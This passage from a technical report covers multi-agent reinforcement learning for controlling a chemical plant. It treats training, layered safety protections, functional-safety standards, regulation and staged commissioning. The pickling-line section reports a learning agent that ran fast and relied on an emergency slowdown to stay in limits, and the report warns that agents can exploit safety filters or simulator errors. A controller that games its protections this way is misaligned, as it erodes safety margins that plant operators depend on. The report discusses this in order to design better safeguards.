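Here $o_t$ is the agent's observation, $V$ its critic's estimate of future reward, and $\delta$ the error that trains both networks. The discount is $\gamma^{\Delta}$ because $\Delta$ minutes pass between decisions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per minute, the battery agent's discount is 0.99 per decision and the hydrogen agent's is $0.99^{15}$, or 0.86, so both give the same weight to a reward an hour away. If both used 0.99 per decision, a reward's weight would halve after about 69 minutes for the battery agent and 17 hours for the hydrogen agent.

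In the steel plant, the agents also act in order, so the hydrogen agent observes the furnace schedule and the battery agent observes the actions of both other agents. When Paizulamu and colleagues removed this ordering, the rewards of the two storage agents fluctuated more, and the battery agent's rewards became clearly less stable late in training. The furnace agent, which acts first, learned about equally well either way.

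Agents can also give less weight to bad results early in training, on the assumption that a partner's exploration caused them. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended this idea, called leniency, to neural networks. In a simple version, the agent judges each action by the best of its last few results. In the climbing game, if the partner acts completely at random, the best of five tries at setting 1 is 11 in 87% of cases, so the agent keeps returning to that setting.

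Such optimism is risky in a plant. A low reward may come from a cold feed or a fouled exchanger, and a lenient agent that ignores that reward overrates a setting that worked once under lucky conditions. It may also ignore real warnings about a temperature limit. Leniency should therefore apply to the economic part of the reward but not to the penalties for breaking limits.

### Freezing and retraining the weak agent

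If the diagnostics point to one agent, the engineer can freeze the others and retrain that agent, as in one round of sequential training. On the worked budget, this takes about five hours, while retraining all 26 agents one after another takes between five and six days.

At best, an agent retrained against fixed partners learns the best response to their current behavior. In the climbing game, if the reactors' agent is frozen at setting 2, the separator's agent can do no better than setting 2, and the team's payoff stays at 7. To improve on that, the engineer would have to fix one unit at setting 1 and train the other against it. A process engineer or an MPC calculation may identify that operating point. Without that knowledge, retraining both agents from a new seed is often a better use of the same computing time.

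Lin and colleagues note that having agents take turns to update doesn't completely remove non-stationarity, because each agent still faces changed partners in the next round.

Copying a central controller gives a slow agent more direct guidance than a shared reward can. In Lin and colleagues' navigation experiments, training the central controller took about 50,000 episodes and copying it took about 7,000. MADDPG, an established method with a shared critic for each agent, needed at least 80,000 to reach a similar reward. Copying only works if the central controller can be trained, which becomes harder as the plant grows.

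The copies can also perform worse than the central controller because they have less information. Suppose the central controller cuts the separator's heat when the reactors are hot and raises it when they are cold. A separator agent that measures only the separator temperature, and reads 470 K in both cases, has to respond the same way to both. Lin and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can persist however long the agents train, unless they receive information that distinguishes the cases. This is another reason to let the example plant's agents read the condition of the recycle stream.

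### Selecting agents across seeds

Combining the best agents from several runs can produce a good team only if the agents work together, and the heating game shows why they may not. If each of ten agents is good in 90% of runs, there is a 99.99% chance that five runs will produce at least one good version of every agent, but this does not account for compatibility between them. Before using a mixed team, the engineer should score the whole team, then continue training it briefly so that the agents can adapt to one another.

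Selection can also favour lucky teams, because the best of many teams on a small set of test episodes has probably benefited from easy disturbances. The final choice therefore needs a new set of episodes. Bhustali and colleagues saved 11 versions of each policy during training, because performance rose and fell, and scored each one over 100,000 simulated episodes of 20 steps. On the worked budget, a test of that size would take about an hour per version, and testing all 11 would take longer than training the team. A plant project could screen all the versions with a few hundred episodes and test only the best few thoroughly.

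### Training against faulty partners

A team of agents that normally works well can fail when one agent does. An operator may switch the separator's agent to manual, a sensor may drift, or an agent may keep sending the same target. If the reactors' agent trained only with a separator agent that worked normally, its training did not include these situations. Bhustali and colleagues warn that agents may coordinate by relying on accidental regularities in their training, and that this kind of coordination generalises poorly.

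The remedy is to include faults in training. In some episodes, the simulator replaces one agent with its old controller, freezes the agent's output, delays its actions or substitutes a version from earlier in training.

The climbing game shows how this can reduce reward. Suppose the separator's agent normally chooses setting 1, but in 10% of steps a fault makes it pick one of the other settings at random. If the reactors' agent can't tell when this happens, setting 1 is still its best choice, but the average reward falls from 11 to 8.4. If faults occurred in more than 39% of steps, the reactors' agent would give up the best operating point, so training with too many faults produces a safe but mediocre team.

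A signal that shows whether the partner is working avoids most of this loss. When the separator's agent is faulty, the reactors' agent can switch to setting 2, which then gives an average reward of 6.5. The overall average becomes $0.9 \times 11 + 0.1 \times 6.5 = 10.55$. The plant's control system already records whether each controller is in automatic or manual, so the agents can use this as an input. A drifting sensor gives no such signal, so the agents must learn to recognise drift from the plant's behaviour.

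There is little evidence for this kind of training in industry. Jang and colleagues included random machine breakdowns, with frequencies based on the factory's records, and their agents learned useful schedules. All the learned schedulers in their comparison trained with breakdowns, so the study doesn't measure the benefit of including them. It also covers only broken machines, not faulty agents. For the example plant, the engineer can measure the benefit by training one team with faults and one without, then switching off each agent in turn and comparing how much performance each team loses.

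## Limiting what a controller can do to the plant

Better training makes harmful actions rarer but cannot rule them out, because no set of test episodes covers everything a plant can do. Engineers therefore put several protections between an agent and the equipment. The table lists them in order, starting with the one closest to the agent.

| Protection | What it can guarantee | What the guarantee depends on |
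|---|---|---|
| Action masking | The agent never selects a forbidden setting | A correct list of forbidden settings |
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing about any single action | – |
| Rule-based bounds | Every command stays within a fixed range and rate | A range that is safe in every plant condition |
| Safety filter | The predicted state stays within limits | The model, the measurements, and the existence of a safe action |
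| Fallback to PID or an operator | The agent no longer controls the unit | Early detection, and a replacement that can cope |
| Interlock on separate equipment | The process stops, with a small and estimable chance of failure | Regular testing, and few demands on it |

### Masks and penalties

Action masks, like those on the sorting and assembly lines, limit the commands an agent can send but not how the plant responds. In the two-reactor plant, the engineer could mask every reactor temperature target above 480 K. If the reactor is at 469 K, the mask allows a target of 479 K, but a PID loop that overshoots the 10 K step by 15% takes the reactor to 480.5 K.

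Penalties don't guarantee that the plant stays within its limits, because the agent trades them off against other rewards. The separator reward from the start of the report subtracts 5 for each degree above 480 K. Suppose a hotter operating point yields 0.10 more reward per step but carries a 10% chance of a single step at 3 K over the limit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the extra reward is worth 0.10/(1 − 0.95) = 2.0, while the expected penalty is at most 1.5. A well-trained agent would choose the hotter point. With a penalty ten times as large, the agent would still choose it if the chance were 1%. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) argues more generally that penalties are not enough to verify that a policy will be safe in service.

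### Bounds around a conventional controller

Rule-based bounds limit how far and how fast an agent can move a set-point. If the reactors' agent can raise its target by at most 2 K at a time, the same PID loop overshoots by only 0.3 K, as long as the loop settles between moves. A stricter design uses a conventional controller to run the plant and lets the agent adjust that controller's output only within a narrow band.

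In *The reinforcement learning-based approach for the adaptive speed regulation*, Bogomolova, Kingsep and Voskresenskii tested two versions of this design on a steel pickling line, where acid baths remove oxide from moving steel strip. The entry section stops while a machine welds each new coil to the last one, and the exit section stops for cutting, but the strip in the acid has to keep moving. Two stores of slack strip keep it moving during these stops. If the first runs empty or the second overfills, the line can be down for a long time.

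A conventional controller calculated a safe strip speed every second from the mechanics of the line, and a single learning agent then adjusted that speed. The agent had two versions. The bounded version could only add speed, by 0 to 9 units, and made no adjustment while either end of the line was welding or cutting. The freer version could add or subtract up to 5 units at any stage. The comparison covered 100 simulated runs of 20 strips each.

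| Controller | Runs that broke a limit |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 27% |
| Conventional controller with the bounded agent | 26% |
| Conventional controller with the freer agent | 43% |

The baseline is high partly because some runs began in the middle of a weld or cut and probably could not avoid a violation. The difference between 26% and 27% is a single run, so the bounds kept the agent from making the line less safe but did not make it safer.

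The freer agent broke limits more often, even though the penalty for doing so was more than 100 times the reward for speed. The line had an emergency system that slowed the strip when a limit was near, which was designed to cover errors in the predicted welding and cutting times. The agent learned to run fast and rely on this system to slow the strip, which left no margin for the prediction errors. Any automatic protection that operates during training becomes part of the plant the agent learns to control, so an agent can also learn to exploit a safety filter or an interlock.

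Bogomolova and colleagues installed the bounded version at the Cherepovets steel mill. Productivity rose by 5% with the conventional controller and by another 1.5% with the learning agent, and the number of pickling defects did not change significantly. These are before-and-after figures for 2019 and 2020, so other changes at the mill could account for part of the gain.

### A safety filter as an optimisation

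Fixed bounds have to be tight enough for the worst plant condition, which makes them needlessly tight the rest of the time. A safety filter calculates the bound afresh at every step. It takes the agent's proposed action and finds the closest action that keeps the predicted next state within limits. For the first reactor's heat input and temperature, the filter solves

$$\min_{Q}\;(Q - Q^{\text{prop}})^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad T_1 + d + bQ \le T^{\max} - m, \qquad Q^{\text{low}} \le Q \le Q^{\text{high}}$$

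Here $Q^{\text{prop}}$ is the agent's proposed heat input, $d$ is the change in temperature over the next step without any jacket heat, $b$ is the temperature rise per unit of heat, and $m$ is a margin for model error. With one action and one limit, the solution is the smaller of the proposed heat input and the largest heat input that satisfies the limit.

Assume that the tank holds 1 m³ of liquid with the heat capacity of water. An input of 1 million kJ/h then warms it by 1.19 K in an 18-second step. Let the limit be 480 K and the margin 0.5 K. The reactor is at 478 K, the cooler feed would lower it by 2.0 K over the step, and the agent proposes 4.5 million kJ/h. The prediction is 478 − 2.0 + 5.4 = 481.4 K, which is too hot. The largest acceptable input is

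$$Q = \frac{479.5 - 478 + 2.0}{1.19} = 2.94 \text{ million kJ/h}$$

and the filter sends that value to the jacket. It would have passed a proposal of 2.5 million unchanged. If the feed in fact cools the tank by only 1.4 K, the error of 0.6 K exceeds the margin and the reactor reaches 480.1 K.

A filter that looks one step ahead can also reach a state where no action is safe. Yao and colleagues set the lowest heat input of the first reactor at 0.65 million kJ/h, which adds 0.8 K per step. Suppose the reactor is at 479.5 K when a hot recycle stream cancels the cooling from the feed, so that $d = 0$. Even the lowest input takes the reactor to 480.3 K. The filter should have intervened several steps earlier.

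One remedy is a *control barrier function*, which Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, list with constrained training among the main safety methods for chemical processes. In a simple version, the temperature may use up only a fraction $\beta$ of the remaining distance to the limit in each step:

$$T^{\max} - T_{t+1} \;\ge\; (1-\beta)\,(T^{\max} - T_t)$$

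With $\beta = 0.25$ and the reactor at 478 K, the next temperature can be at most 478.5 K, so the heat input can be at most 2.1 million kJ/h. The allowed temperature rise shrinks as the reactor approaches the limit. The engineer still has to check that every state the plant can reach, including those with the hottest recycle, has a heat input that satisfies the condition.

The other remedy is to plan several steps ahead and require the plan to end in a state that a simple backup controller can hold. This is model predictive control (MPC) with a different objective, so running the plant still requires some of the modelling that learning was supposed to avoid. The filter's model can be simpler than a full MPC model, because it only has to predict the variables with safety limits. Mesbah (2026), in *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Polices*, describes reinforcement learning as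 typically producing opaque control laws that are hard to deploy where safety matters, and MPC as interpretable and able to account for constraints. A filter of this kind combines the two, so the learned part can be opaque as long as the filter is interpretable.

The engineer also has to decide whether to train the agent with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a policy that does not account for its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. It proves that an agent trained behind a filter converges to the best policy that respects the limits, if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. The emergency braking on the pickling line did not prevent every violation, and it may have been more restrictive than necessary. The proof also covers a single agent in a plant that does not change,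 while each agent in a team learns alongside others whose behavior changes.

### Actions that are safe one by one and unsafe together

With a filter on each agent, two acceptable actions can still add up to a violation. The simplified heat balance from the section on dividing the plant, which merges the two reactors, shows how. With a recycle of twice the feed flow, extra heat $u_1$ in the reactor and $u_3$ in the separator eventually raise the reactor by

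$$\Delta T_1 = u_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}u_3$$

where one unit of heat is the amount that warms the feed flow by 1 K.

Suppose the reactor is at 470 K and the separator is at 460 K, and each has a limit of 480 K, so the separator has more room. The reactors' agent proposes $u_1 = 6$ and the separator's agent proposes $u_3 = 9$. Either action alone would take the reactor to 476 K, but together they would take it to 482 K, which is above its limit.

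One way to protect the reactor is to give each agent its own filter, which assumes either that the other agent will not move or that it will make the worst move it can (here, $u_1 = 10$ or $u_3 = 15$). The engineer can instead give each agent a fixed 5 K of the available 10 K margin. A joint filter takes both proposals as input and makes the smallest combined change that keeps the reactor at or below 480 K. The table compares these options for the proposals above and for a case in which only the reactors' agent proposes adding heat.

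| Protection | Proposals 6 and 9 become | Reactor settles at | Proposals 9 and 0 become | Reactor settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own filter, other agent assumed still | 6 and 9 | 482 K | 9 and 0 | 479 K |
| Own filter, other agent assumed at its worst | 0 and 0 | 470 K | 0 and 0 | 470 K |
| Fixed margin of 5 K each | 5 and 7.5 | 480 K | 5 and 0 | 475 K |
| Joint filter | 4.6 and 8.1 | 480 K | 9 and 0 | 479 K |

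Giving each agent a fixed share of the margin loses little when both agents need their shares and much more when only one does. The loss grows with the number of agents. Ten agents sharing the same 10 K equally would have 1 K each.

Adalat and colleagues give a minimal example of the problem. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) earns the highest reward. A central filter permits all three safe pairs. If each agent may choose only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0, and the team can no longer choose (1, 0).

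One method binds the agents by a contract, in which each agent accepts a lasting obligation and can rely on the obligations of the others. For example, if the second agent must always choose 0, the first can safely choose 1. Software checks all the obligations together before the agents use them, and a learning procedure picks the checked contract that gives the team the highest reward. The agents then need no central filter during operation. An earlier method by Brorholt and colleagues required a fixed order, in which each agent could rely only on the guarantees of those before it.

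In the two-reactor plant, a contract gives the agents unequal margins. If the separator's agent never adds more than 4.5 units, it uses at most 3 K of the reactor's margin, leaving 7 K for the reactors' agent. Adalat and colleagues tested their approach in six environments, and their guarantee assumes a model with a finite number of states. So an engineer would have to divide continuous temperatures into bands and show that no violation can go undetected within a band.

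A joint filter needs both proposals before either takes effect, so it depends on the link between the two control rooms. One reason to use a team of agents is to let each section keep running without that link. The plant can reasonably use the joint filter while the link works and fixed margins when it fails, but switching to fixed margins creates a hazard. Suppose the link fails when the reactors' agent is using 9 K of the available room. Its margin is now 5 K, so it starts to reduce its heat. If the separator's agent immediately uses its own 5 K, the total is 14 K. The separator's agent should therefore hold its heat steady until the reactors have had time to settle.

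Timing also matters in normal operation. Heat added at the separator warms the separator first and reaches the reactor only through the recycle. A joint filter that predicts the reactor temperature 18 seconds ahead would predict no effect from $u_3$ and allow it. The filter has to predict at least as far ahead as the recycle takes to affect the reactor, or limit the temperatures at which the plant would settle, as in the example.

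### A stability condition in training

Filters limit individual actions, but the agents can still drive each other into an oscillation that stays within those limits. Yao and colleagues address stability during training, using Aleksandr Lyapunov's idea that a system settles if some energy-like quantity in it keeps falling.

Their method gives each vessel $i$ its own Lyapunov function $L_i$. They use the output of the agent's critic, which here estimates future cost instead of reward. The cost $c_i$ is the squared distance of the vessel from its target. The sum $L$ of the three functions has to fall, on average, by at least a fixed share of the total cost $c$:

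$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(s_{k+1}) - L(s_k)\big] \le -\alpha_3\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(s_k)\big]$$

In the reactor-separator test, $\alpha_3$ was 0.5. Each agent can calculate its own contribution from local data:

$$m_i = L_i(\text{next}) - L_i(\text{now}) + \alpha_3\,c_i$$

The condition holds if the agents' contributions add up to zero or less on average. The invented figures below show one step.

| Vessel | $L_i$ now | $L_i$ next | Cost $c_i$ | Contribution $m_i$ |
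|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Second reactor | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Separator | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The total is −0.3, so the step meets the condition even though the first reactor moved the wrong way. During training, each agent sends out its own number and receives the sum of the others, so the first reactor's agent would send 0.3 and receive −0.6. When the average total rises above zero, the algorithm puts more weight on reducing cost in each agent's update. After training, the agents no longer exchange anything.

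Yao and colleagues trained the agents five times from different starting points, and all five runs converged. From 100 random initial conditions, the plant reached its target within about an hour. When the researchers increased the standard deviation of the disturbances a hundredfold, the plant still did so on average, but with noisier temperatures. The agents settled faster than nonlinear MPC, with moderate overshoot. Han, Yao and Yin (2024), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control of Large-Scale Processes with Guaranteed Stability*, report that the framework also worked on a second simulated process. Neither work includes a test on real equipment.

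The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The controlled plant has a single long-run pattern of behaviour, which it reaches from any starting condition. Yao and colleagues say that this is hard to verify in practice, and suggest long simulations as an approximate check.
- The condition holds exactly. Training enforces it only approximately, on sampled data and with neural networks.
- Each $L_i$ is zero when its vessel is on target. A separator that is exactly on target has no cost now, but it soon will if the reactors are off target, so the critic's estimate will not be zero.
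- Each agent measures the full condition of its vessel, at the same instant as the others.

Under the theorem, the expected cost also goes to zero. This cannot happen while random disturbances keep pushing the plant off target, as they do in the simulations. The method is best understood as a well-motivated training rule that produced stable controllers in the test, but an engineer should still test the stability of each trained team.

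Even a perfect stability guarantee of this kind would not enforce a temperature limit, because it concerns averages. If the mean squared temperature error is 4 K², errors can still exceed 10 K in up to 4% of steps, or nearly an hour a day. The guarantee does not rule out overshoots like the one in the comparison with MPC, which a safety filter should prevent.

### Falling back to PID or an operator

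When an agent's readings fail or its filter has to correct it repeatedly, it is usually safest to take control away from it. This is easiest when the agents adjust set-points, because the PID loops are already running and only need a new source of targets. The agent's last target may be the problem, so the control system should move gradually to a conservative value chosen in advance, such as 470 K for the reactors. If the agent moves the jacket heat directly, a PID controller has to take over the actuator. Setting the PID controller's integral term so that its first output matches the agent's last command avoids a sudden jump.

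An operator cannot be the only fallback for a fast process. In the tank above, full jacket heat at the benchmark's middle steady state raises the temperature by about 0.19 K per second. An automatic check that detects a stuck command within 5 seconds limits the rise to about 1 K. If an operator takes two minutes to notice and act, the reactor gains roughly 20 K. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also warns that operators who rely on AI can gradually lose the skill of running the equipment by hand. Regular manual operation would help preserve that skill.

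During some faults, stopping the plant is worse than continuing to run it. For example, cutting the feed to the first reactor removes the cooler stream that helps hold its temperature, while the reactant already in the tank keeps reacting. The engineer therefore has to define a safe state for each unit, and the order in which the units move to those states, before giving any agent control.

### Layered protection on a cleaning system

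González-Potes, Felix-Cuadras and colleagues combined most of these protections in a working factory in *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control* (2025), a preprint followed by a journal version. At VivaWild Beverages in Colima, Mexico, two agents set the pump speeds in a system that cleans tanks and pipes, one for the inlet pump and one for the outlet pump. The flow has to stay at or above 1.5 litres per second to clean properly, and the tank has to hold between 100 and 200 litres.

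The agents trained in simulation with limits 20% tighter than the real ones. They went through four stages of increasing difficulty, advancing only after 500 test episodes without a violation. This requirement is useful but only weakly guarantees safety, since a violation rate of up to 0.6% per episode is consistent with none in 500. In service, software replaces any unsafe action with the nearest permitted one. A watchdog shuts the system down if the control program stops responding for 5 seconds, and three failed communications in a row trigger an emergency stop. A separate hardware circuit can also stop the pumps without the software.

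González-Potes and colleagues report no violations in tests of the three cleaning circuits or in production since July 2025. The three tests they describe in detail lasted about 30 minutes in total. Variation in tank volume was 2.9% to 5.3% of the mean, below the industry threshold of 10%, despite forced valve and pump disturbances. The volume ranged from 133 to 180 litres and never came within 20 litres of a limit, so the tests show little about how well the protection works at the limits.

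The agents use only the tank level and their own previous pump commands, because flow meters in contact with the cleaning chemicals wear out quickly and can harbour contamination. Removing the meters saves money but weakens the flow limit. The tank level shows only the difference between inflow and outflow, so if both pumps delivered 20% less than expected, the level would stay the same while the flow fell below what the pipes need. The software has to infer the flow from a model, and a check against recorded data happens only afterwards. Because this limit matters so much, one flow meter outside the agents' control would be a sensible exception.

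The preprint gives 1,769 both as the number of one-second test samples and as the number of cleaning cycles in six months. At the factory's four to six cycles a day, six months would give at most about 1,100 cycles, and elsewhere the preprint mentions hundreds. It also claims formal safety guarantees but lists formal verification as future work. The abstract of the journal version, *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control*, refers instead to formal safety through "learned implicit barriers". The study does not compare the agents with PID or MPC, and staff had previously run the system manually. It is good evidence that layered protections can work together on a real two-agent system, but it does not show whether the agents outperform ordinary automatic control.

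### Interlocks and the functional-safety standards

Of the protections listed, only an interlock on separate equipment still works when the control network, the filter and the agents all fail together. Two international standards govern such interlocks, IEC 61508 for functional safety in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries. They require the owner to identify hazards, decide how much each safety function has to reduce the risk, and design, test and maintain the function to that level. For functions that act less than once a year, safety integrity level (SIL) 1 means failing on fewer than one demand in 10, SIL 2 on fewer than one in 100, and SIL 3 on fewer than one in 1,000.

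Neither standard forbids a learned controller in the ordinary control system. IEC 61511 does limit how much credit that system can receive:

- The owner cannot assume that an ordinary control system causes a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.
- A protective function in that system, such as a safety filter running on the DCS, can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and only if it is independent of the failure it protects against.
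- The owner has to review the hazard analysis before changes that could affect safety, which would normally include installing a team of agents.

Using a neural network as the interlock itself is much harder to justify. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above.

An agent can make an unprotected excursion more likely without changing the interlock, by triggering it more often. Suppose a SIL 2 interlock fails on one demand in 200. If the old controls let the reactor reach the trip point once in ten years, an unprotected excursion happens about once in 2,000 years. If the agents bring it there once a year, an unprotected excursion happens about once in 200 years. The engineer should count interlock trips in simulation for each candidate team of agents and compare the trip rate with the one in the hazard analysis.

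### Government guidance and the EU AI Act

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its principles on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They are recommendations to operators of critical infrastructure and have no legal force. CISA states that humans remain responsible for functional safety, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that such plants require. The main recommendations for a team of agents are:

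- Provide a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds of performance and safety at which that happens.
- Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.
- Add the failure of the AI system, and the steps for bypassing it, to existing safety and incident procedures.
- Log the AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.
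- Test on non-production equipment before moving to the plant.

An operator cannot approve every move of an agent that acts every 18 seconds. The guidance suggests setting thresholds or changes of state at which a person has to intervene. In the example plant, the operators could approve a temperature range in advance, and the agents would hand over control if the temperature left that range. CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the control network without letting outside systems into it. A closed-loop agent has to send commands to the plant, so it should run inside the control network.

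The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They also include safety components of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, when the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The infrastructure category does not cover ordinary chemical production, so agents that optimise set-points in the two-reactor plant, with separate interlocks, would probably not be high-risk. A learned safety function on a gas or district-heating network could be classed as high-risk.

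High-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. A company that develops agents for its own plant can have a provider's duties as well as a user's. The original timetable applied these rules to the infrastructure category from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a project should confirm which dates are in force before planning.

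## Testing, commissioning and running the controllers

The two-reactor plant now has trained agents, a safety filter and a fallback to PID control, but engineers still have to test whether the agents work on the real plant. The safest way is to hand over control in stages, starting with *advisory mode*, where the agents recommend settings and operators decide whether to enter them, and then moving to *closed loop*, where the agents' commands go straight to the control system.

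| Stage | Who acts on the plant | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulator tests | Nobody; the agents run a simulated plant | No broken limit in the planned number of runs for each fault, and a better score than well-tuned conventional control |
| 2. Engineers' review | Nobody; engineers compare the agents' choices with plant data | Engineers can explain the unusual choices, and the expected saving is clear |
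| 3. Advisory mode | Operators, who enter the settings they accept | Engineers have resolved every rejected recommendation, and the period has covered the usual range of weather, feeds and production rates |
| 4. Closed loop on one section | One agent within narrow bounds, with conventional control elsewhere | An agreed number of days without a broken limit or a takeover for safety reasons, a measured saving, and a rehearsed return to conventional control |
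| 5. Closed loop on several sections | The agents, added one at a time | The same as stage 4, repeated after each addition |

A team of agents that fails a stage goes back to training and then starts again at stage 1, because the earlier results came from agents that the plant will no longer use.

### Faults to inject in the simulator

Simulator tests should include the faults that will eventually occur in the plant. Each fault should start at a random time, because a stuck valve that is harmless in steady operation can be dangerous while the production rate is changing.

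| Fault | How to simulate it in the example plant | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Failed sensor | Freeze the first reactor's temperature reading, or let it drift by 1 K an hour | The fallback takes over before the true temperature reaches 480 K |
| Stuck valve | Hold the second reactor's heat input at its present value, whatever the command | All three vessels stay within limits on the other two heat inputs |
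| Lost message | Cut the link between the control rooms for anything from one step to several hours | The agents continue safely on the last values and their reduced margins |
| One agent switched off | Put the separator on a fixed temperature target, sometimes halfway through a change | The plant stays stable with either agent missing |
| Wrong model parameters | Draw the reaction rates, heat capacities and recycle flow from a range at the start of each run | No broken limit anywhere in the range |

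The last row covers errors in the simulator, not faults in the plant. Engineers can set the range from the difference between the simulator's predictions and plant records.

The tests have to include the control layers below the agents. Suppose the first reactor's reading freezes at 468 K while its target is 470 K. The PID loop keeps adding heat because the measured gap of 2 K never closes. At full jacket heat the tank warms by about 0.19 K per second, so it goes from 470 K to 480 K in less than a minute. A simple check for fluctuations can catch this fault, because a working sensor's readings always vary slightly. Engineers can test that check only if the simulator adds noise to its readings. A drifting sensor is harder to catch because each reading looks normal by itself, so the readings have to be compared with something else, such as the vessel's heat balance.

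Some test faults should differ from those used in training. If training cut the link for ten minutes at a time, the tests should also cut it for three hours.

### How many runs are enough

If a team fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, its chance of getting through $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To support a claim about the failure rate at 95% confidence, the engineer needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

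$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

With $p = 0.001$, this takes 2,995 runs, so about 3,000 failure-free runs support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. In the worked training budget, the simulator runs 1,000 times faster than the plant, so a one-day episode takes 86 seconds. The 3,000 runs take three days on one copy of the simulator, or a little over two hours on 32.

A controller that fails on one day in 1,000 fails about every 2.7 years. If the old controls brought the reactor to its trip point once in ten years, the engineer needs about 11,000 simulated days without a failure to support the claim that the agents do no worse. Running those days takes 11 days on one copy of the simulator, or about eight hours on 32 copies.

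The engineer should fix the number of runs and the number of permitted failures in advance. Showing with 95% confidence that a team of agents fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 4,750 runs if the plan allows one failure, and about 6,300 if it allows two. Testing many teams also weakens the result, because a team that fails once in 1,000 runs on average still has a 5% chance of passing. If an engineer tests 14 such teams, there is about an even chance that at least one passes by luck, so the chosen team should pass a second test on new scenarios.

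Rare faults need separate tests. If a sensor fails in 1% of the simulated days, 3,000 runs contain only about 30 sensor failures. Even if the controllers handle all 30, the results support only the claim that they fail on at most 10% of such days. Running each of the five faults 3,000 times would take 15 days on one copy of the simulator, or 11 hours on 32 copies.

The engineer can use fewer runs when a fault is known to be rare. Suppose a sensor fails on one day in 100, and the engineer wants these failures to cause trouble on at most one day in 10,000. The controllers then have to cope with at least 99 out of 100 sensor failures. About 300 successful runs support that, and they take seven hours on one copy.

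All of these results assume that the test days are a random sample of the days that the team will face, but the simulator produces only the conditions that engineers built into it. If it has no rainstorms, 3,000 runs do not test how the team handles rain. An error in the model repeats in every run, so extra runs do not average it out. If the real reaction gives off 15% more heat than the model predicts, and the tests varied that heat by only 10%, the team can pass every run and still overheat the reactor. Day-long episodes also miss problems that build up over weeks, such as fouling.

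Agents can learn to exploit their simulator's errors, so once a team of agents has passed its tests on one model, testing it on a second model, built separately by another engineer, is more useful than another 3,000 runs on the first. A physical test rig also helps. In 2019, Yokogawa had its algorithm control the water level in a three-tank training rig before trying it on a chemical plant (Yokogawa, 2022).

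### Engineers' review

For the review, engineers feed plant data to the agents and look at what the agents would have done. Before Yokogawa's algorithm took control of a distillation column in Japan, the company and the plant's owner used past data to check whether its control was stable and what it did when problems occurred. They used live data to check whether the product was within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the algorithm's instructions.

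Engineers can use recorded data to spot an absurd action by the agent, but not to confirm a saving, because the data contain only what happened after the operator's actions. Once the agent would have acted differently, the rest of the record no longer applies. If the agent would have cut the separator's heat at 14:00 and the operator did not, the temperatures recorded at 14:30 cannot be used to judge the agent's choice. The engineer has to run that case in the simulator, starting from the recorded conditions at 14:00.

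### Advisory mode

Advisory mode also tests how the real plant responds to the controller's recommendations. It works best on slow processes, where an operator has time to consider each one. In a trial at Craft Bank, a Japanese brewery, Yokogawa's algorithm produced a temperature schedule for fermenting a beer. The brewmaster reviewed the schedule and set the temperatures by hand. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336, and the beer met all its quality criteria, according to Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*. A process that needs so few decisions could stay in advisory mode permanently.

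An agent that acts every 15 minutes makes 96 recommendations a day, but one that acts every 18 seconds makes 4,800, too many for operators to enter by hand. Engineers can test the faster agent in *shadow mode*, in which a computer records its choices alongside those of the controller in service but does not apply them. Like tests on recorded data, shadow mode cannot show how the plant would respond to the agent.

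A team of agents can also cause problems when operators accept one agent's recommendation but reject another's. For example, the reactors' agent might recommend cooler reactors because the separator's agent is recommending a change that would send them hotter recycle. An operator who accepts the first change and rejects the second leaves the reactors too cold. The display should therefore present the team's recommendations together, for the operator to accept or reject as a set.

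Operators also tend to reject the strangest recommendations, so no one learns whether those would have worked on the plant, but in closed loop the agent will carry them out. The log should record each rejection and its reason, and engineers should replay the rejected actions in the simulator before going further.

### From one section to several

In the example plant, the separator's agent might go into closed loop first, while PID loops hold the reactors at fixed temperatures. Engineers could let it set its target within 2 K of the operators' usual value, then widen the range each week if nothing goes wrong. At quiet times, operators should practise switching the agent off, so that their first takeover does not happen in an emergency.

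The separator's agent trained alongside the reactors' agent, which is not yet running. Partial commissioning therefore creates the same situation as the fault test in which one agent is switched off, and the team has to pass that test first. Two agents have four combinations of on and off, and engineers can test them all. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations. The 20 that matter most are the 11 that occur as the agents go into service one after another and the nine others in which a single agent is missing. At 3,000 runs each, testing those 20 takes 60 days on one copy of the simulator and about two days on 32.

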